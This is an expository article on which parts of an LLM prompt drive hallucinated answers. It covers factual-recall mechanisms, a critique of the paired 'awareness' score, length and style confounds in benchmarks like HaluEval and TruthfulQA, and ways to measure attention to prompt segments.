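# Which parts of an LLM prompt determine whether generated answers are hallucinated

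## The parts of a prompt and how a language model combines them

A large language model (LLM) answers a question by predicting text one small piece at a time. Some of its answers read fluently but are false or unsupported by the text the user supplied with the question. Researchers call these hallucinations, or fabricated answers, and one way to study them is to trace what an answer depends on. An answer has up to four sources: a reference text in the prompt, the question, the part of the answer already written, and the information stored in the model's weights during training.

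Take an item from *HaluEval* by Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), a collection of 35,000 samples for testing whether language models recognise hallucinations. In shortened form it looks like this:

| Part of the input | Content |
|---|---|
| Reference text | A nine-mile byway begins south of Morehead, Kentucky, and drivers reach it from U.S. Highway 60. Morehead lies on that highway, the historic Midland Trail. |
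| Question | Which U.S. highway leads to Zilpo Road and also bears the name Midland Trail? |
| Answer | U.S. Highway 60 (correct) or U.S. Highway 70 (fabricated) |

The name Zilpo Road does not occur in the passage, so a model has to connect the byway in the passage with the road in the question before it can use the passage. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches the passages and puts them in the prompt. *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (Duan, Yang and Tam, 2024) divides HaluEval inputs into the same three parts and places the reference text directly before the question. Many questions have no reference text. Another input in the paper asks what happens to a person who eats watermelon seeds, and then gives either the correct answer (nothing) or the fabricated one (watermelons grow in the stomach).

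A model's answer becomes part of its input as the model generates it. To produce "U.S. Highway 60", the model predicts the first piece, adds it to the end of the text, and runs again on the longer text to predict the next. By the time it predicts the number, its input includes both the question and the words "U.S. Highway". A mistake early in an answer therefore becomes part of the input for everything after it.

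The same property lets researchers study a model without having it generate an answer. They append a finished answer to the question and examine how the model processes it, as Duan and colleagues did with pairs of correct and fabricated answers. In HaluEval, ChatGPT wrote the fabricated answers on request. Such experiments show how a model processes a false answer it is given, but the model might produce its own false answers through a different process.

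The remaining source is parametric knowledge, the information stored in the model's weights during training. Sometimes it is the only source besides the question. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has no documents and names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. A researcher can delete the passage or block access to the question, but can't remove parametric knowledge in the same way because it isn't in the prompt. Researchers have to infer its contribution from the computation inside the model, or from what the model still answers without the other sources.

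### Two senses of hallucination

"U.S. Highway 70" is factually wrong and also contradicts the reference text. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses "factuality hallucination" for a conflict with world knowledge and "faithfulness hallucination" for an answer that departs from the prompt or the retrieved text.

*HalluLens* by Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) gives an example in which factual accuracy and faithfulness to the prompt require different answers. The prompt contains a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and the user asks where the games took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but unsupported by the document, whereas the false answer, Mars, would have been faithful to it.

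Researchers disagree about which errors count as hallucinations. According to Liu and colleagues, the term first described machine translations unrelated to the source sentence, and only later spread to false statements in general. Bang and colleagues want to narrow it again, to answers that are inconsistent with the input or the training data. On their definition, a model whose training ended in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics, because the answer is consistent with its training data, though out of date. Liu and colleagues instead define a hallucination as any observable claim that is false relative to a reference world. The evaluator must specify that world and a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict.

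The rule matters whenever a prompt contains a passage. A method that makes a model follow the passage more closely will reduce unsupported answers, but it will also produce more false answers if the passage is wrong. A claim that a method "reduces hallucination" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether its developers counted unsupported answers or false ones.

### How information moves between positions

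A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. The vector that represents one token at one layer is that token's hidden state. LLaMA-2 7B, one of the models in the experiments of Duan and colleagues, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states consists of 4,096 numbers. Leaving out some technical details, a layer updates the hidden state of the token at position *i* by adding two terms to it:

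$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the attention output, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network inside the layer.

Attention collects information from other tokens. Every layer has several parallel attention heads. For the token at position *i*, each head assigns an attention weight between 0 and 1 to that token and every token before it, and these weights add up to 1. The head then multiplies a transformed copy of each token's hidden state by its weight and adds up the results. The MLP takes only the state at position *i*, transforms it with the model's fixed weights, and adds the result back at position *i*. Attention is therefore the only part of the model that moves information from one position to another, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023)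 stress in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. The MLPs contribute parametric knowledge, and some researchers describe them as a memory that returns stored facts when the input matches a particular pattern.

A causal mask further restricts attention by setting the weight of every later token to zero, so information flows only forward through the text. When the input runs from reference text to question to answer, the hidden states of the reference text cannot depend on the question, and those of the question cannot depend on the answer. The hidden state at the end of the question is therefore identical whether a correct or a fabricated answer follows, and Duan and colleagues used it as a common starting point for comparing the two.

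The last token is the only position that can receive information from the entire input. The model converts this token's hidden state in the final layer into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, then uses these probabilities to pick the next token. Information from the passage can reach the last token directly, when an attention head at that position attends to the passage. It can also arrive indirectly, when question tokens pick it up in one layer and the last token collects it from them in a later one. These indirect paths make it hard to determine how much any single part of the prompt contributes to an answer.

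### Factual recall in three steps

Geva and colleagues give the best-known account of how these components work together. They studied the simple case in which a prompt has no reference text and the model must complete a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by". Beats Music is the subject, ownership is the relation, and Apple is the attribute the model must supply. They tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on about 1,200 queries each, all of which the model completed correctly. They describe three steps.

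1. The early layers enrich the subject. At the last token of the subject's name, the MLPs add information associated with it. When Geva and colleagues translated this hidden state into vocabulary words, the state for "Iron Man" gave words such as Marvel, Avenger and Stark. In the later layers, close to half of the 50 top-ranked words also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off the early MLPs in GPT-2 lowered that share by about 88%; switching off attention lowered it by less than 30%.
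2. Information about the relation moves to the last token.
3. In the middle and upper layers, the last token attends to the enriched subject, and attention heads extract the attribute that fits the relation. Before extraction the correct attribute ranked about 1,000th, on average, among the words readable from the subject's hidden state. In the output of attention it ranked first.

The evidence for the order of the steps comes from attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen tokens. Blocking the last token's access to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the correct word by up to 60%. Blocking its access to the other words lowered that probability by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers.

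*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter version, in which early layers add information about the subject, middle layers carry that information to the last token, and upper layers extract the attribute. For "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the early layers would load facts about Obama at his name, the middle layers would pass them to the word "of", and the upper layers would single out Honolulu. This version leaves out the relation, which every question contains. In this example the relation is "born in", which distinguishes Honolulu from every other city connected with Obama.

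Later work has confirmed this order in newer models. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters by copying the last token's hidden state from one prompt into another. The receiving prompt asked about the capital of France. Copying from a prompt about the language of France at the middle layers was enough to make the model answer "French", but copying from a prompt about the capital of Japan began to produce "Tokyo" only 10 to 16 layers later. The country's name was already available at its own position, since copying the hidden state there switched the answer in 90 to 100% of cases even in early layers.

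Later studies give less support to the division of labour between components. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, attention in the earliest layers contributes more to recall than the MLPs do. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied the enrichment step in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They found that loading a fact usually took several layers, often not adjacent ones, and that for most facts at least one other set of layers could also load it. An experiment that disables one set of layers may therefore miss that the model can still load the fact through another.

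Even in GPT-2, Geva and colleagues observed extraction by attention in only 68% of the queries. Their account also covers only correct answers to prompts without a reference text. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examines slightly richer prompts, which ask four models about facts that change over time and state which year is meant. Information about the year reached the last token by two parallel routes, one through the subject's final token and one directly, and in most queries it took both. The study doesn't establish whether information from a reference text, which is much longer than a date, takes the same two routes.

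### Attention, influence and truth

Studies of prompts and hallucination measure three different things that are easily confused. Some use attention weights to measure which parts of the input the model attends to. Others measure influence by blocking or replacing a part of the input and recording how much the output changes. Duan and colleagues instead measured how far the last hidden state moved when they blocked the question. A third group of studies looks for what reveals whether an answer is true, often by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts from hidden states whether the answer is correct.

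A token that receives high attention may still have little effect on the result, because a head adds up content weighted by attention and some tokens have little content to pass on. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) recounts the dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace found that altering the attention weights of text classifiers often had a minimal effect on their predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this did not fully rule out attention as an explanation. Those experiments mostly concerned classifiers, not models that generate text. For generated text, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reports that methods that use attention to identify which part of the context led to an answer have been accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others.

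Knowing that part of a prompt influenced an answer is not enough to tell whether the answer is true. Cheang and colleagues point out that the same learned association can lead a model to both correct and false answers. For example, Barack Obama's name often occurs together with Chicago in training text, and a model that relies on this association may falsely answer that he was born there. The same association would help the model answer correctly if asked which city he taught law in, so his name influences both answers.

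Probes have the opposite weakness, because they can show that information is present in a model but not that the model uses it (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this mismatch and its reverse in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the tokens that represent the objects, but replacing those tokens no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count. Language models may not behave the same way, but a probe's accuracy alone cannot rule it out. A probe may also pick up a signal that does not come from the prompt. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) distinguishes between signals that depend on information flowing from the question to the answer and signals contained in the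 answer itself.

In the Kentucky highway example, the measurements could give different results. The last token might give large attention weights to the number 60 in the passage, but the model might still answer "60" with the passage blocked, because it learned the fact in training. After someone feeds in "U.S. Highway 70", a probe might detect the error from the hidden state, whether or not the model would have used that information to avoid the mistake.

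## Setting up a fair comparison between correct and fabricated answers

To study how a model processes a fabricated answer, researchers need a correct answer to compare it with. If the two answers belong to different questions, any difference in the hidden states may come from the questions. Duan and colleagues avoid this by giving the model the same question twice, once with a correct answer and once with a fabricated one.

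### The paired design

The procedure has four steps.

1. Take one question and two finished answers. For the question about eating watermelon seeds, the answers are "Nothing happens" and "You grow watermelons in your stomach".
2. Run the model on the question and the fabricated answer. Record the final-layer hidden state at the last token of the question ($s_1$) and at the last token of the answer ($s_2$).
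3. Run the model on the question and the correct answer, and record the final-layer state at the last token of that answer ($s_3$). The state $s_1$ is the same in both runs.
4. Compare how far each answer moves the state away from $s_1$.

For the comparison, Duan and colleagues use cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point in the same direction and ignores how long they are. It equals 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. They define the awareness score as

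$$\text{awareness} = \cos(s_1, s_2) - \cos(s_1, s_3)$$

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers instead of 4,096, with $s_1 = (1, 0)$, $s_2 = (4, 3)$ and $s_3 = (3, 4)$. Then $\cos(s_1, s_2) = 4/5 = 0.8$ and $\cos(s_1, s_3) = 3/5 = 0.6$, so the awareness score is $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$. A positive score means the correct answer turned the state further from its starting direction than the fabricated answer did.

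Duan and colleagues computed this score on TruthfulQA, a collection of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Of these, 437 come from an adversarial procedure designed to find questions that models get wrong. The table gives the average scores. Its last two columns come from an experiment with added prompts.

| Model | All questions | Adversarial | Non-adversarial | Pro-prompting | Anti-prompting |
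|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.051 | 0.057 | 0.044 | 0.098 | 0.012 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.032 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | 0.035 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.087 | −0.014 |

The averages over all questions are reliably above zero, but they are small compared with the variation between questions. For LLaMA-2 7B, the published test statistic implies a standard deviation of about 0.14. If the scores are normally distributed, roughly 35% of the questions have a negative score, which means the fabricated answer moved the state further than the correct one did. The score would therefore be a poor guide to any single answer.

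Duan and colleagues also draw conclusions from differences between the averages. They attribute the lower scores of the larger model and the chat model to overconfidence. But cosines from different models may not be comparable, and the 13B model scored higher than the 7B model on HaluEval. They also conclude that models are more aware of hallucination on adversarial questions, but the gap between the two groups of questions is only 1.4 to 1.9 standard errors, depending on the model, so it could be due to chance.

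### Encouraging and discouraging prompts

Duan and colleagues added prompts meant to change the model's confidence. An encouraging prompt told the model that it excels at answering the question, and a discouraging prompt told it that it has limited expertise. In "pro-prompting", they put the encouraging prompt before the question when it was paired with the correct answer, and the discouraging prompt when it was paired with the fabricated answer. In "anti-prompting", they swapped the two. For LLaMA-2 7B, pro-prompting raised the score from 0.051 to 0.098 and anti-prompting lowered it to 0.012. They took this as evidence that the score tracks the model's confidence in the answers.

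This experiment gives up the main advantage of the paired design. The prompts come before the question, so the two inputs no longer share the same $s_1$, and the prompt changes together with the answer. Let $h$ and $c$ be the average cosines for fabricated and correct answers, with $E$ and $D$ for the encouraging and discouraging prompts. If each cosine uses the question state from its own input, the average of the two conditions is

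$$\frac{(h_D - c_E) + (h_E - c_D)}{2} = \frac{(h_D - c_D) + (h_E - c_E)}{2}$$

The right-hand side is the average score from an experiment with the same prompt before both answers. For LLaMA-2 7B it is 0.055, close to the 0.051 without any prompt, and for the chat model it is 0.037, compared with 0.035 without a prompt. The difference between pro- and anti-prompting shows only that both correct and fabricated answers moved the state further after the encouraging prompt. One prompt may have increased the separation between the two kinds of answer while the other reduced it, but this cannot be determined from the published averages.

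### Is "awareness" a fair name?

The score supports only the claim that correct and fabricated answers move the final hidden state by different amounts on average, which is narrower than its name suggests. It isn't obvious in advance which should move the state more. If $s_1$ contains the model's prediction of an answer, as Duan and colleagues describe, one might expect a surprising false answer to move the state further than a true one.

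Duan and colleagues say that any score significantly different from zero indicates awareness, but they test only for scores above zero. On HaluEval without the reference text, the chat model scored −0.162, the average furthest from zero in the paper. They mark this score as not significant, although it shows that the model clearly separated the two kinds of answer, in the opposite direction.

Some evidence suggests that the movement is related to truth. Duan and colleagues computed the main direction in which correct answers move the hidden state, did the same for fabricated answers, and translated both directions into vocabulary words. The top ten words for the correct direction include "Correct", "YES" and "Right". The top ten for the fabricated direction include "False" in two spellings, but also "Sad", "nearest" and the German word "automatisch". The awareness score correlates with movement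 along these directions, but this is weak confirmation because both measures come from the same hidden states.

Even a reliable difference between correct and fabricated answers would not show that a model uses that difference to avoid false answers. "Separation score" would be a more neutral name, because the model could be responding to an answer's truth, length, wording or familiarity.

### Choices in the design

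Duan and colleagues supplied both the correct and the false answers. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* instead lets the model answer and then sorts its answers into correct and false ones. Supplied answers provide a matched pair for every question, even those the model would always get right, but the model might never write the false answer itself. A model's own answers contain the errors that matter in practice, but each question usually yields only one answer, so the correct answers tend to come from easier questions and the false ones from harder questions. Researchers can recover pairs by sampling several answers per question and keeping the questions that produced both correct and false answers, but this leaves only questions that the model answers inconsistently.

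Researchers must also decide which tokens to examine. Duan and colleagues read the last token of the answer and treat the question as one block. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* focuses on exact tokens, the few that carry the core of a question or answer. In "What is the capital of South Carolina?", these are "South Carolina" (the subject) and "capital" (the property). If the model answers "It is Columbia, a hub for government, culture, and education", the exact answer token is "Columbia".

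The exact answer tokens have an advantage when answers differ in length. A long elaboration after "Columbia" doesn't change the hidden state there, but it can affect the state at the last token of the full answer. Earlier work cited in the paper also found that probes detect errors best at the exact answer tokens.

The disadvantage of using exact tokens is the extra step of finding them. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* uses GPT-4o for this, and a manual check found it accurate for 99.9% of subjects, 95.8% of properties and 96.6% of answers. The study drops examples in which GPT-4o finds no exact tokens after five attempts, so its results may not extend to questions without a clear subject and property. Using whole segments avoids this step and includes information that the model may have stored at less obvious tokens. The study also trains probes at the final token of the answer and at the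 token just before the exact answer, and finds consistent patterns.

A model's own answers must be labelled as correct or hallucinated, and the labelling method can change the results. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski et al., 2025) compared two common methods with human judgment. One labels an answer as hallucinated if it has a low ROUGE score, which means it shares little wording with a reference answer. The other asks a second language model to judge whether the answer is correct. On 200 answers from Mistral 7B, human annotators agreed with about 40% of the hallucination labels from ROUGE and 74% of those from the judge model. Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the error rates are probably lower in ordinary use.

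The choice of labels strongly affected how good detectors appeared. Janiak and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random fabricated answer a higher score than a random correct one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On one dataset, a detector based on how low a probability the model assigned to its own answer scored 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with labels from the judge model. ROUGE also penalises length, and answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual threshold, whether or not they were correct.

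Studies also differ on refusals. Janiak and colleagues count "I don't know" as a hallucination, while *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* excludes refusals because they are not genuine hallucinations and are trivial to classify. Excluding them fits both senses of hallucination better, since a refusal makes no false or unsupported claim about the subject of the question. Including them can also make a detector look better than it is if it mainly recognises the standard wording of a refusal. A study of how often users receive a useful answer has good reason to count refusals, but should count them separately from hallucinations.

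When a prompt contains a reference text, the comparison needs control passages too. Duan and colleagues tested 1,000 HaluEval questions with and without their passages and found higher awareness scores when the passage was included. But adding a passage also makes the prompt longer and introduces words related to the question. An unrelated passage of the same length would control for the added text, and a passage on the same subject that lacks the answer would control for the topic. If only the original passage raises the score, the answer it contains is the more likely cause.

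### Length and style

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found that correct answers in HaluEval average 2.3 words and fabricated ones 11.2. They trained a simple classifier on six features of each answer: word count, average word length, variety of words, number of negations, whether it opens with a negation, and how much it hedges. The classifier had no access to the question or the passage, but it separated correct from fabricated answers with an AUROC of 0.973. A method can therefore appear to detect fabricated answers in HaluEval almost perfectly while responding only to their length and wording.

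Other paired datasets have the same problem. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about financial filings. The two answers in each pair shared the same question and source text, but the hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0.

TruthfulQA is better matched on length, with averages of 9.4 words for correct answers and 8.6 for false ones, but negation is more common in its correct answers. About a quarter of them open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, and the word "nothing" occurs in 61 correct answers and no false ones. "Nothing happens", the correct answer in the watermelon example, fits this pattern. The six features gave an AUROC of 0.715 on TruthfulQA, which fell to 0.592 when Namjoo and colleagues removed the two that concern negation. They point out that a negative answer is often the natural reply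 to a question about a misconception, so the imbalance comes partly from the subject matter.

These figures show only that style could explain the awareness scores. Another experiment by Namjoo and colleagues comes closer to showing that it does, because it tests classifiers trained on hidden states. They trained a classifier for each of nine pretrained models, using the answers in TruthfulQA, then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the style of a typical correct one. The classifier for Llama 3.2 3B chose the true answer in only 27% of these pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 63% on 131 pairs with natural wording. It had evidently learned to associate the style of TruthfulQA's correct answers with truth. The classifiers for some other models were less affected, and the one for Qwen2.5 1.5B chose correctly in 59% of the style-reversed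 pairs.

Namjoo and colleagues also removed the pairs that contributed most to the imbalance. In the remaining 476 pairs, the six features distinguish correct from fabricated answers barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.528. Training on this subset raised the Llama classifier's result on the style-reversed pairs from 27% to 45%, which is still no better than chance. Recomputing the awareness score on this subset would show how much of it remains once these cues are nearly gone.

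Letting the model write its own answers does not remove the length problem. Janiak and colleagues found that when Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered three sets of questions, the wrong answers tended to be longer. For Llama, a detector that used only the average length of several sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.721. Eigenscore, which compares the model's internal representations of several answers, reached 0.747, and its scores had a 0.83 correlation with answer length. Length may be a real symptom of error here. Janiak and colleagues suggest that models elaborate to keep a false answer coherent, and that early mistakes lead to further ones. A detector can use this symptom, but a study of how the model represents truth has to separate length from correctness.

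### How a longer answer changes the measurements

At the end of the question, the model uses its final hidden state to predict how an answer will begin. After a complete sentence it may predict a new paragraph, and after a bare "Caltech" it may predict a comma or the rest of a sentence. These predictions require different hidden states, so the form of the answers alone can make $s_2$ and $s_3$ differ. A longer answer also gives the last token more answer tokens to collect information from. It is hard to predict whether this raises or lowers the awareness score, and Duan and colleagues do not report checking for it.

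One check is to compare two correct answers to the same question. For the watermelon question, "Nothing happens" and "The watermelon seeds pass through your digestive system" are both true. If the difference in how far these two answers move the state is as large as the difference between a correct and a fabricated answer, wording could account for the awareness score.

Length affects attention more directly, because each head's attention weights must add up to 1. Suppose the last token attends equally to 20 question tokens and to every token of the answer. With a three-token answer, the question receives 20/23 of the attention, or 87%. With a fifteen-token answer, it receives 20/35, or 57%. Real heads don't spread their attention evenly, but every added token takes a share of the same total. Blocking the question would therefore remove more of a head's input when the answer is short, even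 if the answer's correctness had no effect on attention. This matters for Duan and colleagues' question-blocking experiment because it used HaluEval, where the short answers are mostly correct.

Researchers who steer a model toward correct answers can also mistake brevity for truth. Duan and colleagues found a direction for correct answers in HaluEval and added it to the model's hidden state while it was writing. They list greater conciseness among the improvements. In one example, the model had said that two cities are in China and then described each of them. After the change, it answered only "China". The original answer was already correct, so the change only shortened it.

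The most direct remedy is to use correct and fabricated answers that closely match in length and style. "U.S. Highway 60" and "U.S. Highway 70", for example, differ only in the number. When matching isn't possible, researchers can compare answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides answers into four groups by length and tests its detector in each. The AUROC stayed between 0.955 and 0.980, so differences in length cannot explain most of the detector's performance. The AUROC for the longest tenth of the answers was 0.865, with a wide margin of error because only 31 answers were in this group.

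### A checklist for a sound comparison

- Use the same question, passage and instructions for both answers, and change only the answer.
- State whether the model wrote the answers. If it did, check that the correct and false answers come from equally difficult questions.
- Match the answers in length, negation and final punctuation, or report the results separately for answers of similar length.
- Train a classifier on the form of the answers alone, and report its AUROC next to that of the method under test.
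- Measure how much the result changes between two correct answers with different wording.
- Repeat the measurement at the exact answer tokens if the main result uses the last token.
- Check a sample of the labels by hand, and report refusals separately.
- When testing a reference text, include an unrelated passage of the same length and a related passage that lacks the answer.

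## Measuring attention to each part of the prompt

Once the inputs are comparable, the simplest way to measure attention is to add up the model's attention weights for each part of the prompt. The model computes these weights anyway, so one run is enough.

### From weights to segments

Each attention head produces a square attention matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. Information flows from token $j$ to token $i$. Each row sums to 1, and the causal mask sets every entry above the diagonal to zero. The measurement has four steps.

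1. Mark the segments. Record which positions belong to the reference text, the question and the answer. The first token needs a segment of its own, and so do instructions and fixed wording such as "Answer:".
2. Extract the attention matrices from every layer and head. LLaMA-2 7B has 1,024 heads, which produce about a billion weights for an input of 1,000 tokens, so it is practical to keep only the rows of interest. The row that matters for a word is the one before it: the model chooses "60" at the position of "Highway". The row for "60" shows what the model collected after making that choice.
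3. Sum or average the weights by segment.
4. Compare the results across layers and heads.

For a set of receivers $R$ and an earlier segment $S$, the total attention $T$ and the attention per token $M$ are

$$T(R,S)=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\sum_{j\in S}A_{ij} \qquad\qquad M(R,S)=\frac{T(R,S)}{|S|}$$

where $|R|$ and $|S|$ are the numbers of tokens. $T$ is the share of its attention that an average receiver gives to the whole segment, and $M$ is the share that an average token in the segment gets.

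A third measure, the lookback ratio, compares the prompt with the answer so far. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, introduced it as the input to a detector of unsupported answers. For each head, it is

$$\text{lookback ratio}=\frac{M(\text{prompt})}{M(\text{prompt})+M(\text{answer so far})}$$

A head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens has a ratio of 0.5, whatever the lengths of the prompt and the answer. Values above 0.5 mean that the average prompt token gets more attention than the average answer token. Not every paper defines the ratio this way. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) puts the answer's average in the numerator, which gives 1 minus the original value.

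The order of the indices also varies between papers. *Unveiling Knowledge Utilization Mechanisms in LLM-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines the flow from the "key" (the words in a retrieved passage that give the answer) to the question as a sum of $A_{ij}$ with $i$ in the key and $j$ in the question. If rows are receivers, this sum instead measures information flowing from the question to the key.

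The causal mask implies that Wang, Ren and colleagues use $i$ for the source and $j$ for the receiver. They also measure the flow from the key to a short message at the end of the prompt. Key tokens can't attend to that message because it comes later, so if rows were receivers the sum would be zero, but they report a clear flow. A reader who uses the row-as-receiver convention therefore has to swap the two indices. The mask doesn't settle the direction of the flow between the key and the rest of the passage, because the passage has words on both sides of the key. Wang, Ren and colleagues define that flow as running from the key to the passage, but later describe it as running from the passage to the key.

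Averaging over heads makes results easier to present but can hide a specialised head. If one of 32 heads gives 0.90 of its attention to the reference text and the others give 0.02 each, the average is less than 0.05. But if 1,024 heads are tested separately at a 5% significance threshold, about 51 would appear to distinguish correct from fabricated answers by chance alone, so any head that stands out needs a second test on new questions.

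A head's lookback ratio in one model is also a poor guide to the ratio at the same position in another. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) computed lookback ratios for the same hallucinated token in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. The ratios at matching positions had a correlation of only 0.04. Head 13 in layer 30, for example, had a ratio near the maximum in Llama and near zero in Mistral.

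### A worked example

Suppose a model has generated five tokens of an answer and is about to generate the sixth. One head at the fifth token distributes its attention as follows.

| Segment | Tokens | Total attention | Attention per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the input | 1 | 0.40 | 0.400 |
| Reference text | 100 | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| Question | 12 | 0.20 | 0.017 |
| Answer so far, including the receiver | 5 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

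The reference text gets more attention than the question in total, but an average question token gets more than five times as much as an average reference token. The total better measures how much of the head's input comes from the reference text. The average depends heavily on how much irrelevant text the reference contains. If the head gives 0.28 of its attention to the single token "60" and 0.02 to the other 99 tokens combined, the average is still 0.003. When the location of the answer is known, researchers should therefore measure attention to the answer tokens separately.

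For the lookback ratio, the prompt consists of the first token, the reference text and the question. These 113 tokens get 0.90 of the attention, an average of 0.0080 each, while the answer tokens average 0.020. The ratio is $0.0080/(0.0080+0.020)$, or about 0.28. Excluding the first token, which probably carries no information about the subject, lowers the prompt's average to $0.50/112 = 0.0045$ and the ratio to about 0.18, a drop of over a third.

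The lookback ratio also depends on passage length. If the reference text had 200 tokens and still received a total attention of 0.30, the ratio would fall from 0.28 to 0.17. Answers given with long and short passages can therefore differ in lookback ratio even if the head divides its attention between the segments in the same way.

### Attention sinks

The first token's weight of 0.40 is typical of an attention sink, a token that gets a lot of attention but contributes little content. A head's weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token contains anything useful, and the leftover weight can go to the first token because it is always available. That token is often just a marker for the start of the text. Binkowski and colleagues cite research suggesting that sinks help the model by preventing it from mixing the content of different tokens too much.

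Researchers find sinks by computing a sink score for each column of the attention matrix, which is the average weight a token gets from the tokens that can attend to it. Binkowski and colleagues ranked tokens by this score in Llama 3.2 3B and found that the top-ranked token was almost always in the prompt, but lower-ranked sinks were often in the answer.

A sink distorts segment totals if researchers count it as part of the instructions or the reference text, whichever comes first. They can avoid this by reporting the sink separately. They can then divide the other weights by their sum to show how the head distributes the rest of its attention. In the example, the reference text gets 0.30 of the remaining 0.60, or 50%, while the question gets 33% and the answer 17%.

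### What the weights carry

Sinks can get so much attention with so little effect because a weight is only half of what a head passes on. The output of a head at position $i$ is

$$o_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

where $v_j$, the value vector, is the transformed copy of token $j$'s hidden state. A large weight on a very short vector contributes almost nothing. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes measuring the length, or norm, of the weighted vector, $\lVert A_{ij}v_j\rVert$.

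Suppose the first token's value vector in the example has length 0.1 and all the others have length 1. The contributions are then 0.04 from the first token, 0.30 from the reference text, 0.20 from the question and 0.10 from the answer. The first token's share falls from 40% to 6%, and the reference text's share rises from 30% to 47%.

Some sinks have long value vectors. Binkowski and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise hallucinated answers from sink scores alone, and found that it relied mainly on these sinks. The pattern didn't hold in every layer, and they point out that it does not establish a cause. It suggests, though, that deleting every sink before the analysis could discard useful information.

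The norm is also an imperfect measure, because it ignores direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when the head adds them, but their norms still add up to a large contribution. A token can also add a long vector to the hidden state without affecting the choice between "60" and "70".

### Following indirect routes

Neither weights nor norms from a single layer account for the indirect routes from the passage through the question to the last token. Attention rollout, a method that Abnar and Zuidema published in 2020, combines the layers to estimate these routes. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, give the formula as

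$$R^{(1)}=\tilde A^{(1)},\qquad R^{(\ell)}=\tilde A^{(\ell)}R^{(\ell-1)},\qquad \tilde A^{(\ell)}=\tfrac12\left(\bar A^{(\ell)}+I\right)$$

where $\bar A^{(\ell)}$ is the average attention matrix of the heads in layer $\ell$. The identity matrix $I$ represents the part of each hidden state that the layer leaves in place.

Suppose an input has only a passage token P, a question token Q and a last token L, and two layers have the same average attention weights. Q's weights are 0.8 on P and 0.2 on itself. L's are 0.1 on P, 0.7 on Q and 0.2 on itself. After averaging with the identity matrix, Q's weight on P is 0.4, and L's weights are 0.05 on P, 0.35 on Q and 0.6 on itself. Over the two layers, L gets $0.05 + 0.6\times0.05 = 0.08$ from P directly and $0.35\times0.4 = 0.14$ through Q. The rollout value is therefore 0.22, mostly through the question, which is more than twice L's original weight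 of 0.1 on P.

Rollout makes the strong assumptions that attention and the existing hidden state matter equally in every layer and that all heads matter equally. It also ignores the value vectors and the MLPs. It magnifies attention sinks because the first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. If every other token places 0.40 of its attention on the first token in each layer, the averaging step reduces this to 0.20, and the share left for all other tokens after 32 layers is $0.8^{32}$, or less than 0.1%. The results for the passage and the question then depend on that remainder.

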